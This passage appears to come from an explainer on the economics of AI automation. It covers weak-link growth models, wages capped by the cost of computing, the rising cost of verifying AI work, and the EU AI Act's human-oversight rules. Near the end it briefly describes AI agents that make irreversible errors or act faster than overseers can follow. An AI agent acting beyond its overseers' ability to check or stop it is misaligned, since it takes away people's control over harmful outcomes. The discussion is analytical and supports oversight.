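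Jones and Tonetti's history of automation also shows why it matters which tasks machines can do, because most of the benefit came from extending machines to more tasks. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. With a lower elasticity, the estimate falls to 57%. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, and they call this measurement "heroic".

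Jones and Tonetti compare two long-run cases, one in which machines eventually do every task and one in which they never do the last 5%. If machines can do every task, growth can accelerate without limit. If they can never do the last 5%, even infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output only 20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, or about 3.6-fold at the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Between these cases, the share of tasks left to people might shrink towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth might then explode or stay finite.

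Oversight, repair and invention could all be among the last weak links, but the model doesn't guarantee it. Oversight is a stronger candidate because a chain that depends on every link is easy to damage. Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks, since misused AI only has to break one essential thing, such as the financial system.

### What happens when a machine can do the human task

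Now suppose a machine becomes able to do the human task, but it takes nine units of machine input to replace one person. Replacing the person looks very attractive at first. With all nine machine units working on the machine task, one more unit would add only 0.02 to output, so nine units are worth 0.18, while the person earns 1.62.

The company therefore moves machines to the human task, which makes the machine task scarcer and each machine unit more valuable. It stops when 4.5 units remain on the machine task and the other 4.5 do as much as half a person. Output is then 2 / (1/4.5 + 1/1.5) = 2.25. One more machine unit would add 0.125 to output. Replacing the person would take 9 units, worth 9 × 0.125 = 1.125, so the company will pay the person at most that much. The person's income falls by almost a third, even though output rises by a quarter.

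The company still employs the person, who does the job as well as before, but the wage now depends on the cost of the machine alternative rather than on how badly the company needs the task done. Adding machines no longer raises the wage, as the next table shows. The percentages in the table are the person's share of income.

| Total machine input | Output if only a person can do the human task | Person's income | Output if nine machine units can replace a person | Person's income |
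|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 (50%) | 1 | 0.50 (50%) |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.62 (90%) | 2.25 | 1.125 (50%) |
| 91 | 1.98 | 1.96 (99%) | 12.5 | 1.125 (9%) |
| 891 | 2.00 | 2.00 (99.9%) | 112.5 | 1.125 (1%) |

A technical improvement that cut the replacement cost from nine machine units to four would also lower the cap. With many machines, the person would then earn 0.89.

### People stay employed but growth no longer needs them

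The right-hand side of the table is a small version of the economy in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo, who also helped develop the model of new tasks, now assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. Under these assumptions, new tasks can't protect people for long, because computers will be able to do those too.

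Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. His examples of bottleneck work include decision-making, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science, which are close to oversight, repair and invention. He expects machines to be doing every kind of bottleneck work eventually, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, may stay entirely human because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

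Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, human and machine work add together. In the table's example, output is 0.125 × (Q + 9), where Q is the total machine input and the person counts as nine more machine units. Under Cotra's test of removing the people, output would fall by half with nine machine units and by 1% with 891. The loss would be below the test's 25% threshold once machine input exceeded 27. The person earns 1.125 in all these cases, so a steady wage doesn't show that anyone still depends on the work.

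Restrepo argues that total wages won't fall below their pre-AI level. A small group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses everyone efficiently. This argument covers workers as a group, so many individuals could still earn less. It is also weaker if the zone needs land or energy that the machine economy would pay more for.

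The change would be gradual if computing power were the main limit. In the example, the person's income would rise with the number of machines, reach 1.125 when there were three, and stay there. If computing power were already plentiful when a new algorithm let machines do the human task, income would drop suddenly from 1.62 to 1.125. AI companies have been adding computing power and improving their algorithms at the same time, so the transition could differ between occupations.

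The final outcome may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers could manage about 10^21, a 2023 figure that is already too low. Even by the lower estimate for the brain, eight billion people's brains would together perform 8 × 10^25 operations a second, 80,000 times the 2023 figure for computers. If replacing people took that much computing, human work would remain most of the total for a long time. But a machine may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

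In an extended version of the model, machines also do the research. If computing power grows by 20% a year and ideas get harder to find at a rate of β = 2, output eventually grows by 30% a year (0.2 × (1 + 1/2)), even with a shrinking population. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, which rules out the explosive growth that can appear in models of linked technologies, where machines also speed up the supply of chips.

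Restrepo, like Jones and Tonetti, finds that growth depends on people while machines can't do some essential task, and stops depending on them once machines can do everything. They differ over whether machines will eventually be able to do the last essential tasks. Restrepo's formula also counts a unit of unchecked machine work as equal to a unit of human work. If the work needed checking and only people could do it, checking would be an essential task that no amount of computing could replace, and growth would again depend on people.

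### When doing gets cheap and checking doesn't

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build their whole model around this possibility. They compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until mistakes show / expert's experience

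The cost to automate falls as computing power grows, and a fuller version of the model adds accumulated knowledge, which lowers that cost further. The cost to verify falls only if people gain experience or find out about mistakes sooner. A programmer may learn within a second that code doesn't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad. Someone has to be responsible for the result in the meantime, so the cost to verify can be high even if the review takes an hour.

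Businesses automate a task if a machine costs less than a worker, and verify the work if checking it costs less than they are willing to spend. These two choices give four zones, shown here with an example of each.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: faster chip code | Runaway risk zone: a business strategy that takes years to prove right or wrong |
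| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: rewiring an old house | Pure tacit zone: founding a new field of research |

More computing power moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. If people lose experience at the same time, tasks also move from left to right, into the zone where businesses use machines without checking their work. Catalini and colleagues expect businesses to do this knowingly. The business saves the cost of checking, while its customers or the public may bear much of the cost of a failure.

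One of several reasons given for calling human oversight unstable is the loss of junior training, since people become good at checking work by first doing it. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, and a fixed share of it fades each year. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year. Experience settles at (0.4 + 0.1) / 0.1 = 5. If machines take over most of the routine work, so that people spend only 10% of their time on it and the same 10% on practice, experience gradually falls to 2.

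Verification then costs two and a half times as much. A check that used to cost $200 would now cost $500, so a business willing to pay $300 would skip it. The decline in experience is slow enough to miss, because the level would still be 3.1 after ten years. The business could prevent the loss by raising practice time from 10% to 40%, but it would have to pay for hours that produce nothing to sell. Liability for failures could also make businesses willing to pay more than $500 for a check.

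Experts also help to replace themselves, because their corrections of a machine's mistakes become training data that makes the next machine need fewer corrections. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. The Claude Code team's habit of turning past incidents into tests for its AI reviewer has the same effect. One expert who refused to supply corrections would achieve little, because a competitor could supply them.

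Simulators can help people gain experience without doing routine work, but Catalini and colleagues concede that a machine can learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly. The tasks people could train for best would therefore be the ones machines were about to take over.

### Does checking have to take human time?

Catalini and colleagues don't measure either cost, so their conclusion depends on the assumption that checking remains tied to human time. Mathematics is a counterexample. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm a long proof without anyone reading it. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to check a proof by hand but only one hour to confirm that the formal statement says what it should. The checker cuts the human work by a factor of 40, and the saving grows with the length of the proof. But if someone has to confirm every statement, a thousand new theorems still take a thousand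 hours.

Catalini and colleagues accept that proofs are easy to verify. But once a program can carry out a check, they count it as ordinary machine work rather than verification. Verification therefore stays human by definition, however much checking machines learn to do. It is more useful to ask how much checking programs still cannot do, which differs greatly between fields.

The best support for the assumption comes from cases where the goal is unclear. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve often noticed a missing constraint only after seeing an invalid result. A proof checker couldn't have found the missing constraint, because it can only compare a result with requirements that somebody has already written down.

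People can still save time by checking requirements instead of results. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people approve the decisions and contracts that software must follow, and that machines check each change against them. If 20 decisions govern 1,000 changes, people judge 20 short documents instead of 1,000 pieces of code. The proposal, which its author labels as opinion, would work best for software whose requirements rarely change. A missing requirement could let through a fault in all 1,000 changes.

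The approach is riskier for agents that act in the world, because nobody can list everything they might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs and need to supervise the agents as they work. For example, a reviewer may discover that an agent paid the wrong account only after the money has gone. The human time needed to oversee this kind of work could grow with the number of agents.

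### Four reasons to keep a person

These models use "a human role" to mean several different things. For example, a company might have any of four reasons to employ an engineer who approves each new circuit before the company manufactures it, and a different cause could remove each reason.

An engineer may keep a role by being better than a machine at finding faults, as in the model of hierarchies. This advantage lasts only until a machine has enough knowledge to find the same faults, and small improvements in AI can reduce the engineer's pay well before then.

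The engineer may instead be cheaper than an AI system. Suppose the engineer charges $200 for a review that an AI system could do equally well on chips that rent for $150. The company would use the AI system. If a shortage raised the rent to $400, the company would go back to the engineer, even though the engineer's work and fee hadn't changed. In Restrepo's model, workers keep their jobs for this reason, and their pay can never rise above the cost of the computing that would replace them.

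A third possibility is that the law requires people to keep a role. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. They are also meant to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

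Human oversight measures only have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so it may be enough for a person to be able to step in, without making every decision. The strictest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. An online edition of *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

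A company needs far more people if they must approve each of a machine's actions than if they only need to be able to stop it. Google's cooling system can act 288 times a day. If a person spent two minutes approving each action, approvals would take 9.6 hours a day at every data centre, while an operator with a stop button can watch several systems at once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that oversight can cost enough to defeat the purpose of using autonomous agents. It also warns that a stop button may not help when an agent acts faster than people can follow or does something irreversible.

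Article 14 protects oversight only. It doesn't require a person to repair a failed system or invent its successor, and it probably doesn't cover much of the work in these stacks, such as writing faster chip code. Lawmakers can also change it. While it is in force, a legal requirement can keep people in work even if machines are better and cheaper. Of the other reasons, only preference can do that.

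Customers or owners may prefer a person. Restrepo doubts that this will protect many jobs. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch", and suggests that enough computing could make up for whatever people miss. His argument is convincing when people mainly want a result, such as a cure, but less so when they want a person involved. Jones and Tonetti list professional sport among the tasks that machines may not take over for decades, but even a robot that ran faster than every athlete wouldn't replace a race between people. Catalini and colleagues expect people to pay more for live theatre and handmade goods because their supply is limited.

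People may also prefer to keep certain decisions for themselves. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* argues that even an agent with better foresight than the engineers may have no right to decide, because the project's owners must answer for the costs and risks. Better AI should make it easier for people to use their authority, without taking it from them.

The three human jobs depend on these reasons to different degrees. Few customers care who repaired a server, so repair depends almost entirely on whether people are better or cheaper than machines. Inventing new methods is similar, since a faster algorithm is equally useful whoever found it. Choosing goals depends much more on preference and authority. Oversight can rest on all four reasons, so it is the most likely of the jobs to survive on paper.

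The role could still become a formality, because a company can satisfy a rule by appointing someone to watch a system they no longer understand. Comprehension audits try to catch this. The two people who confirm a biometric match must have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and they can't get that from a job in which the machine does everything. If regulators enforce the requirement, companies will have to pay for staff to get the practice that Catalini and colleagues expect companies to cut.
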